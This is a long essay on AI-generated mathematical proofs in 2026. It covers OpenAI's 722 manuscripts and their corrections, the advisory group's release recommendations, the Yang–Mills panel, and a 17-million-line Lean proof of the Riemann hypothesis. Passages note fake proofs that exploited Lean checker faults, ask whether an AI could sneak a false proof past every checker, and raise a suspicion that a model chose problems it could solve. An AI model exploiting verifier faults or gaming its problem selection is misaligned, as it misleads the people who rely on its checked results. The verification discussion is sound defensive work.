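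Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. If each family has one main result, roughly 216 were left without a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could have problems. A Lean version doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct either, since the two may not match, as happened with Navier–Stokes.

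### The first corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that failed as a result. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), drawing on Retraction Watch, adds that OpenAI revised 14 more. OpenAI repaired proofs, corrected claims, clarified hypotheses and dependencies, and updated a citation. The withdrawn manuscripts now carry notes explaining the gap, and earlier versions of corrected papers remain public.

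Accounts differ on who found the error. OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, citing Scientific American. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* contains both versions. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff and an outside reader noticed the error separately. If OpenAI's version is right, its audit found the error the day after publication and could presumably have found it before the results were released.

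Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see one error spread to several manuscripts. He thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. Readers would then have had about 156 families to start on, still too many to read by Christmas.

The published figures have barely changed since. On 29 November Infobae still reported three withdrawals and Lean versions for about 42 percent of the main results, although OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalizations. The repository may have changed without reporters noticing. Infobae also cites a report in The Conversation that some of the corrected papers had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions, so more than three manuscripts were wrong on 6 October.

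### Who is reading them

Most people who have described their reading covered only part of the material. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages, overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. He expects acceptance to take time.

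Readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her it "would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

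Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination." This is weak evidence of an error, because a model can easily misclassify a surprising claim as an impossible one.

Nobody seems to have divided up the reading the way Terence Tao divided up the Equational Theories Project. In his blog post *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit complains that the repository is a disorganized mess and that the useful news about it is scattered across X. He scrolled through long lists of papers before realizing he had seen only a fraction of them. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the results, but had given no dates by 10 October.

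OpenAI found readers in advance for one later result, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that it announced on 26 October. The hypothesis is, roughly, that any method for k-SAT with three variables per condition needs a number of steps that grows exponentially. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c’è anche Kakeya* reports that the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams agreed to examine and explain the proof. Impagliazzo and Williams had both been involved in the 2010 argument over Vinay Deolalikar's paper.

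The three asked OpenAI to publish the model's text and the Lean proof immediately, so that anyone could examine them. They also wrote an open letter asking other researchers how to check the claim and how to support students while research methods change. The letter asks what rules should govern early access to results, conflicts of interest and the use of unpublished material, and how to credit people for checking, correcting, simplifying and explaining a proof. Few researchers have built careers on finding errors in other people's proofs, so the answer to the question about credit may determine how many of the October manuscripts anyone reads.

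### What a random sample could show

Readers could learn a good deal about the collection by checking a random sample. Suppose they draw 60 of the 722 manuscripts at random, check them thoroughly and find no errors. About 5 percent of the collection, or some 36 manuscripts, could still be flawed. In that case, each draw would have a 95 percent chance of picking a good manuscript, and the chance of picking 60 good ones in a row would be about 0.95⁶⁰, or nearly 5 percent, which is low but too high to rule out.

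A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the size of the clean sample, which here gives 3/60, or 5 percent. This percentage falls slowly as the sample grows. To be equally confident that no more than seven manuscripts are flawed, readers would have to check about 250 and find nothing wrong.

If the sample does contain errors, the estimate is still rough. Finding three flawed manuscripts out of 60 gives an estimated error rate of 5 percent, but the usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent, or from about eight to a hundred flawed manuscripts in the whole collection.

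These figures assume that readers notice every error in the papers they check. If they miss half of the errors, finding none in a sample of 60 is compatible with roughly 70 flawed manuscripts instead of 36.

Readers could use their time better by sampling only the main results without a Lean version. If there are 216 of these, a sample of 60 would cover more than a quarter of them. If all 60 were sound, readers could say with the same confidence as before that no more than about nine of the 216 were flawed. Somebody would still have to compare the roughly 156 main results that have a Lean version with their Lean statements, but this is much quicker than refereeing them.

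Sampling main results also avoids counting one mistake several times. The sign error invalidated three manuscripts, and readers who drew all three would have recorded three failures. Similarly, if errors usually spread through a family, 60 sound manuscripts from 20 families are not much better evidence than 20 that each come from a different family.

The readers would have to report on every manuscript they drew, including the unpleasant ones. If ten of the 60 were so badly written that the readers gave up, the other 50 would no longer be a random sample, because errors are probably more common in papers nobody can follow. If those 50 were all sound, the readers should report 50 sound and ten unknown.

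So far people have chosen manuscripts because they know the problem or because it is famous, which could mislead them about how many in the whole collection are flawed. Suppose, hypothetically, that 72 of the 722 manuscripts concern famous problems, and that OpenAI took special care over these, so only 2 percent are flawed, compared with 10 percent of the other 650. People who read all 72 would find one or two flawed manuscripts and expect about 14 in the whole collection, but there would be about 66.

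The bias could also go the other way, since proofs about famous problems may be longer and harder, and so more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI also seems to have treated at least one of them differently. Free Press Journal reports that people edited the zeta function paper for readability, and that neither this result nor a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of objects came from OpenAI's standard procedure. A careful reader of the zeta paper would learn very little about the other 721 manuscripts.

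Buzzard's 30 manuscripts were not a random sample either. He mentioned a single Lean proof, which is a much lower share than the 42 percent reported for all main results, whether it is counted out of the 30 or out of the seven that interested him. Number theory may be harder to formalize than the other subjects in the release. His figures are useful to number theorists, but they should not be extrapolated to all 722.

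Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. That seems reasonable. The known withdrawals amount to 0.4 percent of the manuscripts, but the share with errors could be higher, because an error in a manuscript that nobody has opened can't lead to a withdrawal.

### The Buckmaster dispute and the advisory group

OpenAI had consulted a group of mathematicians about how to release the October results. The group grew out of a quarrel over the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI announced to reporters on 8 September before publishing it. The Next Web reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on related problems, released their own preprints with Lean proofs. Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, works for OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

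Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to find a solution, according to Lee's article. OpenAI denies this and disputes Buckmaster's account of how the company's work began. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates the start of the effort to 1 September.

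The proof can't settle who is right, because two groups can reach the same idea separately and a model can reuse an idea without citing it. Outsiders would need records of who had access to the mathematicians' files and what material the agents received. The allegation is serious beyond the study of fluid flow because, as Axios pointed out, it raises the question of whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work.

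Mathematicians were also angry about how OpenAI had announced the result. A joint statement signed by more than 8,000 people, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, criticized the company for rushing the result out, leaving no time to write it up properly or cite earlier researchers. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI responded to the statement by contacting some of the mathematicians who later formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

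According to AGMAI, OpenAI proposed an external advisory board, but the people it approached decided, with OpenAI's agreement, to set up an independent group instead. They then invited others to join. Some reports, including Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, say that OpenAI formed the group. The nine members include Martin Hairer, Timothy Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard. They are unpaid for this work and have no power over any company's decisions. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides technical support.

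Hairer expected the companies to ignore some of the advice and use the rest for publicity. He joined anyway, partly because mathematicians who refused to say how to do better could hardly complain afterwards. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites." In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi doubted that advising the companies was worthwhile, arguing that they could easily have hired mathematicians to teach them academic standards if they had been interested. He thought mathematicians would do better to organize among themselves.

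### What AGMAI asked for and what OpenAI did

The group asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like and received over 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) came out on 29 September, a week before the October release. It advises mathematicians who fully understand a result and take responsibility for it to share it as usual, by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. The remaining recommendations are mostly for results that nobody yet understands. The table compares them with what OpenAI and the press have reported about the October release.

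| Recommendation to AI companies | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Not followed |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Largely followed, about a month after OpenAI first mentioned the results |
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Uneven; OpenAI promises better citations in future |
| Write each proof as a readable, conventional paper | Uneven; OpenAI promises better exposition in future |
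| Use a repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Partly followed: changes are recorded, but in OpenAI's own repository |
| Don't use the results as marketing | Disputed |
| For each result, give the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time and the cost | Mostly not followed: no name or prompts, summaries for 10 of 372 families, and only average computing use |
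| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Partly followed: about 42 percent of main results |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Partly followed: the total number of problems, but no list of failures |
| Fund the work of understanding the results, with independent non-profits choosing the projects | Promised funding, but had set no dates by 10 October |

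The recommendation about literature searches followed complaints about the ten results OpenAI had released in August. One of those results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in very high dimensions. Scientific American reports that the proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper and presents it as original. One of that paper's authors accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing his research. AGMAI wants a company to cite the paper that first introduced an idea even if the model found the idea independently. This seems right, because a reader needs the reference either way.

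AGMAI calls for each Lean file to come with a challenge file for comparator, and suggests machine-readable links between the paper and the formal proof. If formalizing a result would take too long, the paper should clearly state how much of it Lean has checked.

The results are harder to judge without knowing how the problems were chosen. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspected that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not reply when the magazine asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model could have favoured questions it was able to answer, and solving one of those is less impressive than solving a problem that people had tried and failed to solve.

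International Business Times describes the published manuscripts as the results OpenAI judged significant enough to release. So the unpublished problems may include both failures and solved problems that nobody found interesting. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Specialists could use them to see which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on and to help estimate how many of the published proofs might be wrong.

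OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. AGMAI declined to say whether OpenAI had followed it and left that judgment to the mathematical community. Woit found this baffling, since the people who wrote the recommendations were best placed to judge. The group may have wanted to avoid acting as OpenAI's regulator, but its silence allowed misunderstandings. AGMAI had said that its involvement did not validate the results, as Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports, but Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs.

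Woit concluded that OpenAI had completely ignored the recommendations. The table doesn't support "completely," but the omissions matter. OpenAI could easily have published the prompts, unless it regards them as a trade secret. Without them, nobody can repeat the experiment even after the model becomes available.

### Objections and welcomes

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* had anticipated much of this in June. It objects to companies announcing results on "market timelines," before mathematicians can evaluate them, and calls for results to keep appearing in peer-reviewed publications. It also seeks to protect the principle that nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. The October manuscripts arguably meet that standard because they are public, although a proof that experts can't follow meets it only nominally.

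The declaration also asks mathematicians to consider whether a less powerful tool would be enough, even if it delays their results. It calls for public computing facilities and for research laboratories independent of the industry. More than 2,600 people have signed it. Ulrike Tillmann, who wrote the International Mathematical Union's endorsement as its vice-president, later joined AGMAI.

In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman disputes the declaration's premise. He argues that it is more about preserving the culture of mathematics than its values, and that cultures rarely survive a big technological change intact. He would rather mathematicians develop new ways to recognize human contributions, new standards for publication and tenure, and new ways to evaluate machine-made results. Some of this is compatible with the declaration, which also asks for new policies on publishing and reviewing.

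The Association for Human Mathematics went further in a statement published the day after the release (AHM 2026). It wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models. It called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. A boycott would not remove the manuscripts, and somebody would still have to find out which ones are wrong. But OpenAI did decide alone when hundreds of specialists would face this work and how much of it there would be.

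Michael Douglas of Harvard was delighted with the release. He said the day marked the start of "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics, and he ranked it above the Navier–Stokes solution. For anyone who wants an answer to one of the 372 questions, a doubtful proof is often a better starting point than none, because its errors may be repairable and even a failed argument can suggest a method. Such a proof is most useful when the reader can follow it.

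Meta took a more conventional approach a few days before OpenAI's release. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta said its Muse Spark model had helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems. The mathematicians used an ordinary chat window and put their names on the papers. Six papers with authors who can answer questions are easier to check than 722 without them.

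Many mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October were excited by the progress but critical of the companies, according to Hindustan Times. They complained about nearly impenetrable papers and details kept secret, and did not think the companies were keeping their promises to be more transparent.

### What preprint servers and journals let through

By publishing on GitHub, OpenAI avoided the filters that most mathematicians have to pass. The main one is arXiv, the site where they post preprints. Its moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but they don't referee it. Since 2023 arXiv has required authors to report significant use of AI tools that generate text. It doesn't let them list such a tool as an author, and it holds every named author responsible for the whole paper.

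In late 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting survey articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because too many were arriving, many of them written with AI. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped letting newcomers post with only a university email address. Those without an earlier paper on the site now need an established author in the field to vouch for them.

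These rules keep out some people who have never written a paper and want to post a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They also keep out the occasional amateur with a good result, such as Liam Price, unless a mathematician helps. They do little to stop established mathematicians who post one AI-generated paper after another and say they have checked them. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports a sharp rise in mathematical submissions to arXiv and says that AI-written papers are flooding many journals.

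Journals have more power to refuse papers, but their editors are still working out how to assess those written by AI. Large publishers such as Springer Nature and Elsevier won't accept an AI system as an author and ask people to disclose how they used one. The Leiden Declaration recommends putting this disclosure in a separate section of each paper and including the software and computing resources used. It also suggests that journals might require a human description of the central argument, a formal proof where appropriate, or an outside review before submission. Timothy Chow's objection that people may lie to avoid the extra work applies to any such rule.

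For the October manuscripts, the authorship rule matters most. A journal needs a person who will answer the referee's questions and take responsibility for mistakes. None of these proofs has an author a journal could accept until a mathematician understands it well enough to do both.

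## Proofs too long for anyone to read

A journal would struggle to find a referee for either of two proofs that AI companies announced in autumn 2026. OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory exists consists of 1,147 pages of prose and about a million lines of Lean. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and published it only as Lean code, about 17 million lines long. Reading that code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take more than eight years. OpenAI gave its proof to five physicists, who at first kept it private, while Alpöge put his files on the web for anyone to check.

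### The Yang–Mills panel

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe every known force except gravity, and its predictions agree extremely well with experiments. But nobody had shown that the theory makes sense as mathematics without approximations. Solving the Clay Mathematics Institute's problem requires constructing the theory rigorously in four-dimensional space-time (proving its "existence") and proving that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

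On 26 October OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved existence for Yang–Mills theory. It also claimed to have constructed quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and the force between them, and "a unified completion of the Standard Model," the theory of all known particles. According to OpenAI, its models produced the prose proof for Yang–Mills on 9 September and finished the Lean version on 16 October. The company announced its results on the Kakeya conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis the same day as the Yang–Mills result and published the model's text for both, but it gave the Yang–Mills manuscript only to a panel.

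OpenAI had asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form and lead the panel. According to the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, he recruited Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Jaffe helped found the Clay institute and, with Edward Witten, wrote its official description of the problem.

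The panel said that before releasing the proof it "would like to be convinced that it is correct," Hindustan Times reports. The panel later explained that OpenAI had brought it an important claim that it had neither expected nor asked for, so it thought it should check the claim carefully before distributing it. It compared this check to arXiv's moderators looking at a paper before posting it.

Nine mathematicians had examined OpenAI's proof for the unit-distance problem before the company said anything in public, and this had worked well. With Yang–Mills, OpenAI announced the result before the proof had been checked in this way. Critics replied that arXiv does not publish an extraordinary paper's title and abstract while withholding the text. The three computer scientists who examined the Exponential Time Hypothesis result had asked OpenAI to publish that proof immediately, and AGMAI, the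 mathematicians' advisory group, now called for immediate publication of the Yang–Mills proof too.

On 10 November the panel said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, but not the manuscript. Mint reports that the physicists had checked whether the formal theorem matches the problem, but wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose proof. Other physicists could have made the same comparison in public if they had been given the code. Keeping the manuscript secret achieved little after the release, because within hours people were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the Lean code.

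About a month after the announcement, the panel acknowledged that its decision had caused considerable controversy and published the rest, but it still defended the delay. The manuscript covers pure Yang–Mills theory, a theory with quarks, and the proposed unified theory. The physicist Peter Woit called the panel's assessments of the last two highly incomplete. He also objected that the unified theory can't be a completion of the Standard Model because it lacks the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in that model. If he is right, any particle physicist with the manuscript could have pointed this out on 26 October.

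### What kind of existence?

Woit also disputes that OpenAI has solved the existence half of the Millennium problem. His objection depends on how mathematicians try to construct the theory. They replace space-time with a finite grid, on which every quantity is well defined. Then they make the grid finer and larger and try to show that the results converge. Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers developed powerful techniques for this in the 1980s, and OpenAI's proof builds on them. Witten told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s."

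Suppose a quantity takes the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.99, 0.01, 0.999, 0.001 and so on, on successive grids. These values don't approach a single limit, but they all lie between 0 and 1, and a standard theorem guarantees that any such list contains infinitely many entries that do. Here the odd-numbered entries approach 1 and the even-numbered ones approach 0. A proof of this kind, called a compactness argument, shows that at least one limit exists, but not which one it is, whether there are others, or what properties it has. A limit of the grid theories could even be a theory of particles that never interact, in which case the mathematics would be sound but the result wouldn't be Yang–Mills theory.

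Jaffe and Witten's description excludes existence proofs by compactness unless other techniques also establish properties of the limit, such as a mass gap and the axioms expected of a quantum field theory. Woit argues that OpenAI's proof is exactly the kind they exclude. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that, by the paper's own account, the work proves neither a mass gap nor the uniqueness of the infinite-volume limit, the theory on an unlimited grid.

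The panel judged that the proof settles the existence part, but doesn't seem to have answered Woit's objection directly. Jaffe's presence on the panel gives its judgment some weight, since he helped write the exclusion. Witten called the proof a "very important milestone" and guessed that the mass gap is still "pretty far off." His praise doesn't settle the dispute, because his and Jaffe's description says that even a detailed construction in a finite space would be a major breakthrough. A result can therefore be a milestone without solving half the prize problem.

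To answer Woit, the panel would have to list the properties of the limit that the proof establishes and show where the Lean code states them. This may be hard, because there seems to be no standard list of checks for deciding that a quantum field theory is the Yang–Mills one. Running Lean again would not help, because Woit and the panel could agree on every line of the code and still disagree about what the problem asks for.

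### Seventeen million lines on the web

Alpöge announced his proof on 20 November in a four-page note. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, he started in earnest on 6 October, made the decisive step on 15 November by combining several known methods, and had a generalized version the next day. That version covers the zeta function and the closely related Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19. It does not cover the wider classes of functions for which mathematicians expect the same result to hold.

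Alpöge had steered the research, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude suggested, among other things, how long to make a chain of theta lifts, which carry information from one kind of function to another. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* reports that Alpöge acknowledged a limited mastery of some of the mathematics in his proof.

Alpöge published no paper. In a later post, which Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes, he said he had not wanted "any slop writeup attached to this problem" and did not think he could produce a readable one. He wrote of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles." The Yang–Mills panel had also hesitated to release a text that nobody vouched for, but Alpöge published the formal proof on the day he made the claim.

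Eight days earlier, in a blog post titled *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. Buzzard had OpenAI's October release in mind. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

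The Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to check on the first question, because its formal statement was already in Mathlib:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes the trivial zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and 1, where the zeta function has no finite value but Lean has to assign it one anyway. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have written it to suit that proof.

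Other famous theorems and conjectures are much harder to state. Buzzard's post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The start-up Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them. If someone had announced 17 million lines of Lean about either result, experts would have had to spend a long time on the definitions before the result of a kernel check meant much.

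### What the checkers ran

Compiling a proof this size takes a powerful computer. Anthropic had earlier sent Buzzard 13 million lines of Lean that prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and his computer ran out of memory trying to compile them. He declined to comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, so the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The best public record of the Riemann checks comes from Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who had asked for OpenAI's list of failures, finished most of his checks on the day of the announcement. This table combines his log with the running times that Head Topics reports:

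| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare the copy of Mathlib with the official one | All 8,322 files identical, byte for byte |
| Recheck every file with Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
| nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche, a new checker | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
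| lean4lean | All accepted, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |
| Compare the five theorems with trusted statements | All match |

In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers and developers declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. The Mathlib Initiative and the non-profit that develops Lean endorsed the statement. By then, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same raw proof file. The volunteers had also written a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and used comparator and a mode of con-leche to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

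The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that accepted the raw file. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own run of that check and his full run of comparator were both unfinished on 22 November. Presumably someone else had finished the kernel check first. His kernel had already accepted the files one by one, so the unfinished runs were extra precautions.

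*An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran the checks again and found no errors. A volunteer project called rh-trim ran the proof through nanoda and two other checkers, one in C# and one in Java, and all three accepted it. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication and a two-year wait.

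Alpöge's proof had convinced the Lean developers in about a day, whereas the Yang–Mills panel took 15 days to publish any code. The panel's job was harder, because it had to decide whether a formal theorem captured a problem with no agreed formal version, while for Riemann a program did the matching in minutes. But openness also meant that readers of the Riemann proof did not have to trust Sutherland, who had run his checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, because Rubinstein and dozens of others could run them too.

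### What the confidence rests on

In July, a fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture got past both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of the checker nanoda, which made agreement between checkers less reassuring. Lean's developers responded by shipping checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes the first of these, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel to be written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner.

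The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that all the accepted definitions can be interpreted as sets so that every accepted theorem is true. `False` is not true under any interpretation, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it, whether through a programming mistake of the Collatz kind or a flaw in the logic that Lean uses.

The guarantee holds only if set theory is free of contradictions, as nearly all mathematicians assume. It also covers con-leche as written, not the compiler that turns it into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, under the name con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. Rust's compiler is very unlikely to have exactly the same fault as Lean's. Such faults were a practical concern because Sutherland compiled the library with Lean 4.33.1, apparently the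 last stable version with the text-handling fault that Trail of Bits had used for its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A suspicious reader could still object that Claude wrote con-leche, the proof that con-leche is reliable, and the Riemann proof. Lean's official kernel checked the reliability proof, so con-leche's guarantee is not fully independent of that kernel. But other people had already written nanoda, another of the checkers. To get a false proof accepted by every checker, Claude would have needed to find a fault in each one, including those in C# and Java, and exploit them all in the same file. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone told it to.

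That leaves the definition of the zeta function, which none of the checkers can verify. Number theorists had examined it over several years, and Mathlib contains many theorems about the function that would be hard to prove if the definition were wrong. Sutherland also tested whether the new proof yields other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

An equivalent statement of the Riemann hypothesis can be much easier to vet. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is true exactly when, for every positive whole number n, the divisors of n add up to no more than H + eᴴ log H, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28, and the bound is about 28.32. A formal version of this inequality does not involve the zeta function, and a reader can test its definitions on small numbers.

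Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that Sutherland put the probability that something is wrong at about zero. That seems fair, since the statement is one line of Mathlib and so many different programs accept the proof.

### A refutation needs checking too

On the day of the announcement, Jennifer Nielsen claimed on X to have found a potentially fatal flaw. On 23 November, two days after the joint statement, she wrote that "the code is deciphered and it does not prove Riemann," and linked to a preprint of her own. The journalist Jesse Singal traced how her claims spread. Four accounts, with roughly 170,000 to 264,000 followers each, reposted one of her posts, and the AI critic Gary Marcus amplified her claims. Singal thinks her claims may have moved the prediction markets a little.

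Doubt was reasonable at first, given what had happened with the Collatz conjecture. But a critic of a formal proof has a different task from a critic of an informal one. It isn't enough to call a step unconvincing, because the checkers have traced every step back to the axioms. If the code really fails to prove the Riemann hypothesis, something more specific must be wrong, and the critic can show others where:

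- **The theorem differs from the hypothesis.** The critic would have to show where it departs from Mathlib's statement. Two comparison tools found no difference.
- **Mathlib's statement is wrong.** The critic could name a number at which Mathlib's zeta function behaves differently from the real one.
- **The proof assumes something extra.** The assumption would appear in the axiom list, which contains only the three standard axioms.
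- **The checkers accepted an invalid step.** The critic could isolate the step and use it to prove `False`, as Kiran Gopinathan did within days for the fake Collatz disproof.

"It does not prove Riemann" is most naturally read as a claim of the first kind, and anyone with the files can test it by running comparator. That comparison is much stronger evidence than even a detailed account by a person of what 17 million lines of code do. Gopinathan's few lines of Lean persuaded everyone because other people could run them.

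Woit makes a different type of objection to the Yang–Mills claim, that the theorem isn't the one in the prize problem. He does not say that the code fails to prove the theorem. A reader can test his objection by looking for the exclusion in the official description, but no one can dismiss it by running a program. A language model can write a plausible refutation as quickly as a plausible proof, and experts need some time to tell an objection like Woit's from a baseless one.

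### Looking for an argument people can follow

The Yang–Mills panel had a text from the start, but it has not yet led to understanding. Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Head Topics that the result gave certainty without clarity, and that for physicists the reasoning is the real result. The AI-written explanations that outsiders derived from the Lean code may help, but they also need checking because, as with the paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, a prose account can describe a different argument from the one Lean accepted.

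People first tried to make the Riemann proof's code smaller. The rh-trim volunteers found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the library, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Most of the rest builds tools for it, including established theories that Mathlib had never contained. Deleting everything the main theorems do not use removed only about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

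Then Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released a rewrite that he and his colleagues made with Claude. He had the definitions expanded into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the old file boundaries had hidden, and put the result back into compact form. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. The compact version has about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. A second version has about 300,000 lines, with explanations and a guide for human readers.

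The compact version also lets more people check the proof. The original takes 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the compact version takes one or two hours on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory. Lean's kernel, comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron all accept the compact version. An outside developer using a $100 ChatGPT subscription said he had finished about 70 percent of his own short version when Anthropic's appeared.

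ITHome estimates that the compact version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. It scaled this down from Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages for the original, but he has since said that figure was a joke. Nobody knows how long the argument would be in prose, and Alpöge expects people can simplify it a great deal.

He still does not understand all of it. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein has posted a draft explaining the methods to other mathematicians. When Sernau released the short version, he stressed that it came without a paper and that no mathematician had yet read it from beginning to end.

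## Scientific claims that no program can check

In October 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. The study estimated that a person could take in 34,700 nanograms of one of these chemicals a day. The American daily safety limit is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 420,000 for a 60-kilogram adult. The study gave this figure as 42,000, which made the intake look like more than 80 percent of the limit instead of about 8 percent.

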